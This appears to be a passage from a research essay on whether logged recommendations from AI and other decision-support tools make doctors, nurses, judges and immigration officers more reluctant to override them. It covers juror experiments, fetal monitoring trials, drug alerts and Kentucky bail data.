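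In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI, then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. The team's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the plaintiff after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the result without AI.

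AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Deference doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist rejected the AI's flag. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care than one, or they may have valued the first reading because the AI could not have influenced it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, since no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag.

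The study also had no version in which the AI missed the bleed. The second reading might therefore narrow the gap in blame between radiologists who disagreed with the AI and those who agreed with it, or it might lower blame equally for both. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that radiology practices must weigh the lower legal risk against the longer reading time.

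Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, thinks the penalty already discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients then go through needless tests and anxiety. The experiments support his claim about blame, but neither involved observing radiologists at work.

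### When the AI recommends an unusual treatment

Doctors can also protect themselves by choosing the treatments that other doctors choose. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's unusual advice takes a greater legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 US adults in March 2020 for their paper *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

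In the study's scenario, a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany. German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent. The team therefore recruited physicians from four German academic hospitals to stand in for those experts, and a sample of German adults for comparison. After exclusions, they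 analysed answers from 1,202 Americans, 248 German physicians and 1,358 other Germans.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose, against the AI | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

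The article prints the German physicians' second figure as 60.07, but its statistical tests fit 6.07.

Both teams conclude that people care about standard care and the AI's advice. The table shows that among Americans in 2020, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 with or without the AI's support. In 2023, those effects were 0.42 and 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues are right that the pattern held, but the AI's support raised the rating only about a third as much as before. The teams recruited through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently, so a change in public attitudes may not fully explain the drop.

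The German physicians also favoured doctors who had the AI's support, but mainly when the dose was unusual. The AI's support raised their rating of the unusual dose by 0.76 points. For the standard dose the difference was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The asymmetry therefore persists when experts judge the case, although the physicians were more lenient overall than the other groups.

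The comparison is different for a doctor deciding whether to accept a recommendation, because rejecting the advice also changes the dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, rejecting it lowered the rating by about 0.7 points among both Americans and German physicians in the newer study, and by about 0.5 among German adults. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings in all three groups.

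Tacconelli and colleagues call these close ratings statistically equivalent, but their test was lenient. For the Americans, ratings could differ by up to about 0.8 points and still count as equivalent, even though they treat a 0.7-point penalty as a real effect. The American data suggest that any penalty is small, but the German physicians' answers are consistent with a penalty of up to 0.67 points for rejecting unusual advice.

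A doctor's risk of blame for overriding a recorded objection therefore depends on what the AI objected to. If it objected that she was departing from standard care, she loses the protection of both standard care and the AI's advice by overriding it. She faces little or no extra risk if she follows standard care when the AI recommends something unusual.

### How far the results apply to real lawsuits

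Apart from the appendicitis trial, these experiments gave people a short written case and collected individual answers. Real jurors hear lawyers and opposing experts, then discuss the case until they reach a verdict. For example, an expert could tell them that a bright line on a scan often looks like a bleed, which might reduce the penalty for overriding. Discussion could increase or reduce that penalty.

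Ratings of reasonableness also differ from verdicts. The lowest average in the newer study was 4.73, above the midpoint of the scale, so a doctor could get a lower rating for overriding the AI and still win the case. Bernstein's yes-or-no question is closer to what a jury decides.

Researchers can't easily check this against real verdicts because, according to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years. But as Tobia and colleagues point out, the parties to a settlement also consider how a jury would probably decide, so jurors' attitudes can affect cases they never hear.

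In Bernstein's cases, the AI was right every time it disagreed with the radiologist, which may be the largest gap in the evidence. This is partly unavoidable, since a radiologist who correctly overrides a false flag harms nobody, so nobody has a reason to sue. But following a false flag can cause harm. In the stroke case, a patient without a bleed may need t-PA to save brain tissue, and may go without it if the radiologist defers to a false flag. None of the experiments asked jurors to judge a radiologist who did this. If jurors blamed her as much as one who missed a bleed, she would have much less reason to defer.

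The chemotherapy experiments come closest to testing how jurors would judge a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a false flag, because the doctors who accepted the AI's advice harmed their patients by doing so. Those doctors received the two highest ratings in the first study, which suggests jurors would be fairly forgiving of the radiologist.

### Could malpractice law force doctors to rely on AI?

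The experiments measure how people apply current malpractice law. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that the legal standard itself would change as AI improved. Under malpractice law, a doctor must show the ordinary skill and judgement of a competent doctor in the same position. They reasoned that once software was demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, a competent doctor would use it, and one who refused would fall below the standard.

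The same change would make it risky to override the software. A doctor who followed it would meet the standard of care even when it was wrong, while one who overrode it would take what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". They expect insurers to be reluctant to allow overrides. They also expect patients to find it hard to prove that a doctor was wrong to follow the software, because they would have to show that she should have overruled a system with a better record than her own.

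Hospitals would then have less reason to pay for doctors who seldom dare to disagree with the AI. Froomkin and colleagues worry that if software made nearly every recorded diagnosis, future systems would learn mostly from earlier software's decisions. A consistent error could then persist because no doctor had treated those patients differently and found a better result.

Froomkin and colleagues accept that software with a better average record can still be wrong about a particular patient. They say that relying on an obviously absurd diagnosis could be negligent, and that a doctor who believes the software is wrong has a duty to step in. So the law would allow a sound override, but the doctor couldn't be sure a jury would recognise it as sound. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, proposes a narrower duty to rely on AI, which would arise only when an institution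 has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgement.

The experimental evidence that this pressure is growing is mixed. Tobia and colleagues predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common, but the preference for accepting it was weaker in 2023 than in 2020. But the 2023 answers are now three years old, and medical AI has improved a great deal since.

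Changes in the law may add to the pressure. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body whose summaries of the law influence US courts, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. It shifts the standard of care from customary practice towards reasonable care. Froomkin and colleagues expected the push towards AI to be strongest under such a standard, because a hospital could no longer defend itself by showing that other hospitals didn't use the software either.

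Their assumption that AI will outperform doctors is also much less speculative than it was in 2019. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI. If so, doctors in those areas would usually be right to defer to the AI, and the penalty for overriding it would prevent more bad decisions than good ones. But the penalty would also leave fewer independent decisions that could reveal the AI's remaining errors.

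### Expecting doctors to know when the AI is wrong

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it, which leaves individual doctors to work out when to trust it. Doctors must avoid both relying on wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its conclusion, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The three researchers call this an almost "superhuman" burden. They want hospitals to share it through guidelines, training and feedback on how patients fare.

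In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Patil says that the expectation "creates hesitation" and threatens patient care. But a hesitant doctor has reason to favor the AI only if wrongly overriding it brings more blame than wrongly following it, as Bernstein's experiments suggest.

The three researchers also cite evidence that people consistently see physicians as more liable than hospitals, AI companies or regulators. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm involving AI, but also experiments in which institutions attract more blame. A JAMA viewpoint, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), suggests that doctors could argue in their defence that the hospital is responsible under new guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition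 for Health AI. That defence might reduce a doctor's blame for both kinds of error, but it would not necessarily narrow the difference between them.

Some doctors already worry about the record itself. One of the ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) was concerned that documenting whether they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation could affect their liability. Physicians quoted in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wondered how a malpractice court would treat the recommendation.

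## What doctors and nurses do when machine warnings are kept on file

Doctors can worry about a record without changing how they treat patients. To find out whether legal risk changes treatment, researchers need to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) uses the US military's health system, which treats both groups, to measure defensive medicine, meaning care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

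### Patients who cannot sue

Active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice if a military doctor treats them on a base, but retirees and family members can. Anyone in the system can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

Base hospitals might treat all patients differently from civilian hospitals, so Frakes and Gruber measured the difference between service members' care on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for family members, who can sue in both places. For example, if service members received 8 per cent less care on base than off it, and family members received 3 per cent less, the hospitals themselves would explain 3 points and the service members' inability to sue on base would explain the other 5. The researchers also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

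NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarizes research that drew on the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital stays. The researchers used two methods, which gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, though they don't consider that conclusive.

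A repeat head scan is a diagnostic test, so the 22 per cent is the more relevant figure for the radiologist. But the study compares patients who cannot sue at all with patients who can. A recorded objection only changes a patient's chance of winning, so its effect is probably smaller. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be on a salary. A doctor who is paid for each test has another reason to order it, and might keep ordering it even if nobody could sue.

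*Defensive healthcare practice* (2024), a systematic review of interview studies, found that clinicians who ordered tests of little value mostly seemed to fear a bad outcome more than a lawsuit. This is compatible with the military results, in which doctors who were safe from lawsuits still ordered 78 per cent as much testing. But interviewees may not want to admit that they were protecting themselves. The review found that the link between fear of lawsuits and overuse was clearest in maternity care, where a machine stores the baby's heartbeat throughout labour.

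### How the fetal heart trace became evidence

An electronic fetal monitor continuously measures the baby's heart rate, using ultrasound or an electrode, and records it as a line called a trace. Alternatively, a nurse or midwife can listen to the heartbeat at intervals, typically every 15 to 30 minutes during active labour.

With the older method, the file contained only the figures a nurse had written down. A trace also preserves every brief irregularity between them. LSU Law's *Fetal Monitors* explains that when a child is born with an injury, the family's lawyer searches the trace for a departure from normal, and usually finds one. A deep, prolonged slowing of the heart clearly means trouble. Many other patterns are ambiguous, but they look important once everyone knows the baby was harmed.

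In *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*, De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025) quote an obstetrician's account of an experiment on this kind of hindsight. Experts read a set of traces and judged the care. Six months later they were given the same traces and told of a bad outcome, and experts who had approved of the care now said the doctors should have acted differently. The same risk arises when someone who already knows about a bleed reviews a radiologist's decision to dismiss a faint mark.

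### What the trials found

*Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low, 2026), a bulletin for US midwives, summarises a review of 13 trials that compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals in more than 37,000 women. A relative risk of 1.63 means the outcome was 63 per cent more common with continuous monitoring.

| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
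|---|---|---|
| Caesarean birth | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Vaginal birth with instruments | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |

Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* that for every 667 women on continuous monitors, one fewer baby has a seizure and 15 more women have a caesarean. A follow-up at age four found equal numbers of children with cerebral palsy in the two groups, so the difference in seizures matters less than it might seem.

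These results don't rule out a benefit. The interval for deaths is wide, from a fall of 41 per cent to a rise of 23 per cent, because deaths are rare even among tens of thousands of births. Most of the trials are also more than 20 years old. The 15 extra caesareans imply that fewer than 4 per cent of the women in the comparison groups had one, while about a third of US births were caesareans by 2017. The number of extra operations could therefore be quite different today.

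Professional associations of American obstetricians, midwives and maternity nurses caution against routine continuous monitoring in low-risk labours. But De Vries and colleagues report that more than 85 per cent of American women in labour have it.

Efforts to read the traces better have not solved the problem so far. De Vries and colleagues cite a trial of 47,062 women in which software that helped staff interpret the traces did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. A review of AI systems for the same task also found no improvement for newborns.

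### How far fear of lawsuits explains the monitors

Sartwelle, Johnston and Arda's *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics* (2017) attributes the use of fetal monitors to defensive medicine. It argues that doctors and hospitals believe a trace protects them in court, and that this belief is a myth. The article is openly polemical, and its lead author works at a law firm.

De Vries and colleagues found more mixed reasons for monitoring babies' heartbeats continuously. Three of them spent 121 hours on an American labour ward in 2018 and 2019, shadowing nurses, midwives and doctors. Staff used continuous monitoring partly because they feared lawsuits, but also because of training, hospital policy, workload and what they believed patients wanted. One person called litigation "the elephant in the room", while an obstetrician insisted that the main goal was to keep the baby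 from harm. Another obstetrician had watched a mother lose a baby whose heartbeat staff had checked only at intervals. She thought preventing even a very rare death was worth some unwanted caesareans, and a promise of no blame would not change her mind. In WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, the journalist Sarah Kliff says hospitals also keep the monitors for business and efficiency reasons.

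The legal risk seems lopsided. Obstetricians often say nobody sues them for performing a caesarean, only for not performing one. An older report from the National Academies cites a finding that 80 per cent of obstetric malpractice claims in Massachusetts involved an alleged failure to perform a caesarean. It also notes that no data existed on how many caesareans were done purely to avoid being sued.

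Some of the obstetricians doubted that a trace would protect them, since lawyers can find an expert to interpret almost any trace for or against the doctor. Following common practice may protect them more. In earlier research, De Vries's team found that when medical evidence conflicts with common practice, courts usually side with common practice. Doctors who had followed their professional association's evidence-based advice often lost in court. Once nearly every ward monitors continuously, a doctor who listens at intervals is taking a legal risk, even if her colleagues privately agree with her.

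The trials cannot show how many of the extra caesareans were defensive, because continuous monitoring gave staff new information and a permanent record at the same time. Staff may have operated because they believed a false alarm or because they feared having to explain it later. A monitor that displayed the trace and then deleted it would help separate the two motives, just as the disappearing mark would in the proposed test with radiologists.

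### Radiologists who discard the software's marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, is the closest older equivalent of the AI that flagged the head scan. Radiologists have argued for two decades about whether to keep its marks. The principal engineer at R2 Technology, a CAD manufacturer, estimated that customers had already discarded more than 8 million readings, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD marks* (2005).

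Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who studied malpractice suits in Illinois, saw no obligation for radiologists to keep the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) software after signing the report. If CAD had marked the place where a cancer later developed, he said, a jury would assume the radiologist had made an error. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist with experience as an expert witness, recommended keeping the marks. He thought a missing record would look like concealment, and that a radiologist was "better off defending a mistake" than having no data to show. A stored record could also prove that the software, like the radiologist, had missed the cancer.

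In the Ohio case *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, the plaintiffs accused radiologists of overlooking a cancer. For the trial, a defence expert ran computer-aided detection (CAD) software on the film, and it did not mark the cancer. The jurors found for the defendants, though nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced them.

But lawyers who rerun the software years later may not get the same result. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, pointed out that CAD might mark a tiny calcium deposit in only one of several runs on the same film. A radiologist who had kept the printout from that run would struggle to prove that the mark was a fluke.

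Ridley's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (2015) reports that the argument resumed that year. Berlin compared a CAD mark to an informal chat with a colleague, which nobody files as a medical record. Jonathan Mezrich and Eliot Siegel replied that radiologists bill for CAD, which makes it more like a formal consultation. They also warned of spoliation, the destruction of evidence, which courts can hold against whoever destroyed it.

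Most radiologists seem to have followed Berlin. In a survey reported in Mezrich and Siegel's *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (2013), 71.1 per cent of the 45 respondents said they rarely or never archived the marks, and 82.2 per cent worried that archiving them would lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The survey was small, and people who worry about lawsuits may have been more likely to answer it. Some clinics may also have discarded marks because that was the default setting.

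If fear did play a part, these radiologists responded by getting rid of the record instead of deferring to the software. Ridley reports that 61.7 per cent of the survey's respondents rarely or never changed a reading because of CAD. About nine in ten always used it, and Siegel suspected that they used software they didn't rely on partly because of the fee, about $12 per examination in many places. Dismissing a mark was also medically defensible, because most marks were false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* describes a study in *Radiology* which concluded that experienced radiologists could ignore marks on areas they judged normal or benign without falling below the legal standard.

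Newer systems may make it harder to discard the record. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists would have AI findings sent automatically to both the image archive and the reporting system, along with the software's accuracy figures. Carey describes a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that would let radiologists reject an AI finding from within the image archive. Sergey Morozov, who presented the project, stressed that somebody should then check the rejected findings. Radiologists who used to delete marks to avoid dealing with them would have to either follow them or visibly override them.

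### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. The software logs their responses, and according to those logs, doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which the override rate for drug-interaction warnings ranged from 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent.

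Clinicians may override an alert even when they have to give a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians had to pick a reason from a list to override it, but they still overrode about 60 per cent of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of the 742 overrides, the clinician chose a reason that promised later action, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the patient's chart. These reasons recorded what the clinician planned to do, but not whether she thought the alert was wrong.

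The 98 free-text comments were more informative. Some clinicians disagreed with the recommendation or wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, while others left the matter to another physician. Since everyone who overrode the alert had to pick a reason, the study can't show how often they would have overridden it without that requirement. Picking from a list also takes seconds, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals that require a written explanation.

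Doctors don't dismiss every kind of alert so readily. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. They overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4 per cent of the rest. A doctor who knows that a patient has already taken the drug safely has good evidence against the alert, although some doctors may simply have been renewing a prescription.

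The override rate also varied from 4 per cent in emergency care to 57 per cent in rheumatology. All these alerts left a record, so record-keeping cannot explain the difference.

### Why the log has so little effect

Most of the alerts are false alarms or trivial. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92 per cent of those alerts clinically insignificant. If only 8 per cent of alerts matter, even the overseer in the earlier example, who faced extra blame of 5 and stopped at any chance of harm above 10 per cent, would override a typical alert, and she would usually be right. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

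Doctors may stop looking for the 8 per cent. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. Habitual overriding is the opposite of defensive deference, but in both cases the overseer is no longer using her own judgement.

A log can also make a doctor afraid to override a warning only if she expects somebody to read it, and many hospitals may hold thousands of logged overrides that no one has ever opened. Suppose she thinks that one harmful override in fifty will ever lead to a claim or a complaint. Extra blame of 5 then counts as only 0.1 in her decision, and her threshold returns to almost the 20 per cent it would be with no extra blame.

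If courts tend to side with common practice, a doctor who overrides an alert that nearly all her colleagues override may also have a reasonable defence. On labour wards, common practice is to use fetal monitors, so the same tendency would discourage doctors from doing without them. This could explain why fear of lawsuits seems to matter so much more for fetal monitors than for drug alerts, although none of these studies tests the explanation.

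The alert figures therefore show that logging alone does not make doctors generally compliant. They can't show whether logging has any effect, because they cover only logged alerts. Doctors who override 87 per cent of logged alerts might override 95 per cent if the software kept no record.

The protections doctors have when they override drug alerts could also weaken as software improves. If an AI objects twice a week and is usually right, its overseer will have few false alarms to cite in her defence. Her colleagues will usually follow its objections, so her override will stand out in the log and in court.

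### When a nurse needs a doctor's approval

Nurses often share a decision with people who have more authority. In earlier focus groups that De Vries's team held with 7 physicians, 18 nurses and 18 midwives, participants explained continuous monitoring partly by saying that another clinician had insisted on it. The researchers call this "deflection of responsibility". In a separate study, midwives described the monitor as sharing responsibility and as something that "covers your back". On the ward that De Vries's team observed, the official policy supported listening at intervals, but most patients got a continuous monitor when they arrived in labour. The exceptions were mainly the nurse-midwives' patients.

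A hospital can make staff more likely to defer to an alert by limiting who can override it. Suppose software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the nurse thinks another illness explains the readings. She can follow the alert by drawing blood, but she needs a doctor's approval to override it. If drawing blood takes five minutes and finding a doctor takes twenty, she has a reason to draw it even when she is sure the alert is wrong.

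She also risks being disciplined for overriding the alert, but only if she turns out to be wrong. She may take that risk more seriously than a doctor takes the remote chance of a trial, because a supervisor can read the log the next morning. The approval rule could reduce this fear, because a doctor who agrees with her on record shares the blame. If she can reach a doctor within a minute, the rule might even make her more willing to override the alert.

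## Judges and caseworkers who depart from a recommendation

The studies of fetal monitors and drug alerts could not separate the effects of belief and blame. Evidence from Kentucky's bail courts comes closer. Judges there could already hear a computed risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state also began recommending how to act on it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that change to measure the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction.

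### How Kentucky judges set bail

After an arrest, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge sets bail in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used the same checklist to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. It had twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about the person's criminal record. For example, a pending case added seven points and a past felony conviction added one. The total ran from 0 to 24, but judges heard only whether it was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

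The new law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who wanted to require money from a low-risk defendant had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

Under the law, the state recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 per cent, so a cut-off of 4 would have matched their existing practice.

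### What belief and blame predict

Judges already had access to the risk level behind the recommendation, so if a recommendation only informs them, the law should not have changed their bail decisions. If it also protects them from blame, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

Albright's model of the second theory has a judge weigh two losses. Releasing someone without money costs the judge p × M, where p is the chance of misconduct and M is the damage to the judge's reputation if it happens. Requiring money costs q × D, where q is the chance that the defendant stays in jail and D is what the judge loses by jailing someone. Misconduct after a judge has required money costs the judge nothing, because the caution then looks justified. The judge therefore chooses lenient bail when

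p < q × D / M

Suppose D is 1, M is 4, and half of the defendants who must pay stay in jail. The judge then grants lenient bail when the chance of misconduct is below 12.5 per cent. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation when a released defendant commits misconduct, and this halves M, the threshold doubles to 25 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance of misconduct is now released without paying, although the judge's opinion of the risk hasn't changed.

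### Two ways to measure the effect

Albright first used a difference-in-differences design to study about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the law. She compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who fell under the recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. If something unrelated had made all judges more lenient that summer, the high-risk group would show it too. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group, from a starting level of 31 per cent. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. But the checklist had changed in March 2011, so there are fewer than three months of data from before the law to check that the two groups were following similar trends.

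The other design uses only defendants near the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is much like someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, because the label also changes from moderate to high at the cut-off, and the share of defendants with a past felony conviction rises from about 40 to 60 per cent. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

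A further complication was that the law made the risk level, previously optional, a compulsory part of every call. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the prediction and the recommendation on the same day. To estimate how many, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Cut-off | What changes at the line | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
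|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high | The label, felony records and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If the label affects all judges equally, the first row implies that they were using it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). In the other 20 per cent, the label was new, so the recommendation's own effect is

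6.2 − 0.2 × L

where L is the effect of the label at the upper cut-off. L can't be more than 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of it has to fit inside the earlier gap of 6.5. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put the figure at 50 per cent.

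These bounds don't account for noise in the estimates. The 80 per cent figure is especially uncertain because the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 isn't statistically significant. Even so, with the other figures unchanged, the lower bound stays above zero as long as judges used the levels in more than about 51 per cent of cases.

Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the judge would have learned almost nothing from the label. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66 per cent.

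### Why judges might have followed the recommendation

The Kentucky results are hard to explain if recommendations influence judges only by informing them, but the results don't show that the judges were protecting themselves. Some may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, and others may have disliked having to give a reason, even a two-word one. The recommendation may also have carried information. A "moderate" rating shows how a defendant compares with others but not how likely misconduct is, so a judge could have taken the recommendation to mean that moderate was safe enough. This explanation fits the zero-score misdemeanours poorly, but it could account for part of the effect near the cut-off.

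Albright's direct evidence for blame is anecdotal. For instance, during New York's bail reforms, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The Minneapolis Fed's summary of Albright's paper is worded more cautiously. It refers to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would cover effort and obedience as well as blame.

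The judges also kept much of their independence. If lenient bail rose from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent, they still required money in more than half of the cases where the state recommended against it. These figures don't show whether those departures were accurate. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group, found that reforms built on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, because some of the defendants whom judges began releasing without payment would otherwise have paid and been released.

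Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool, most often because they didn't find it helpful, according to interviews described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. After years of public pressure, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores to judges. People seem unlikely to be afraid of departing from a recommendation they find uninformative.

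### From cover to exposure

Kentucky judges chose release, the risky option, more often when it was recommended, which is evidence that a recommendation protects them from blame. A recorded objection favours the safe option and exposes anyone who goes ahead anyway to blame. It is reasonable to infer the second effect from the first, since both depend on people comparing the decision with the advice, but Kentucky never recommended detention, so its data can't test this inference. The two effects may also differ in strength. In the malpractice experiments with brain scans, contradicting the AI added much more blame than agreeing with it removed.

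Albright gives examples of how departing from a recommendation can expose people to blame. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. A school therapist, imagining a colleague who ignored a high-risk flag, asked, "you're just going to let them go?"

By protecting judges from blame, recommendations to release might even have improved decisions in Kentucky. Needless detentions are hard to see, so judges already have a reason to be too cautious, and a recommendation to release offsets some of that caution. A recorded objection to release would instead add to the pressure from the blame judges already face, so it is more likely to make them too cautious.

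### Judges who face an election

The best field evidence on exposure comes from elected judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, where an algorithm recommends detaining high-risk defendants. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow that recommendation just before the vote, and their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

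Fear of scrutiny explains why judges deferred to the algorithm more in the weeks before an election much better than trust does, since a judge's trust is unlikely to have risen before the vote and fallen right after it. The algorithm recommended the safe option here, as most recorded objections do.

But the judges may have been responding more to voters than to the algorithm. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the release looks bad in an attack advertisement with or without a risk score. Albright cites an earlier finding by the same three researchers that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which suggests that publicity alone can make judges cautious. If the recommendation exposes judges to criticism, they should become harsher mainly towards defendants it marks as high risk, whereas judges who are only being cautious should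 also jail more of the defendants rated low risk.

Pretrial misconduct hardly changed around the elections, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't lead to more effective use of algorithms. The extra detentions may have been mostly needless, but a small benefit would be hard to detect. If judges jailed an extra 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and 30 per cent of those would otherwise have committed misconduct, the overall rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

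### When the tool stops recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made roughly the opposite change to Kentucky's in 2017, when it altered its risk tool so that it never recommended release. Previously, the tool could recommend detaining a person, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases then fell by about half, from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent.

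Officers could still release people, but they no longer had the tool's recommendation to protect them from blame. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release. Some of the fall in releases could therefore come from officers who didn't try because they expected to be overruled.

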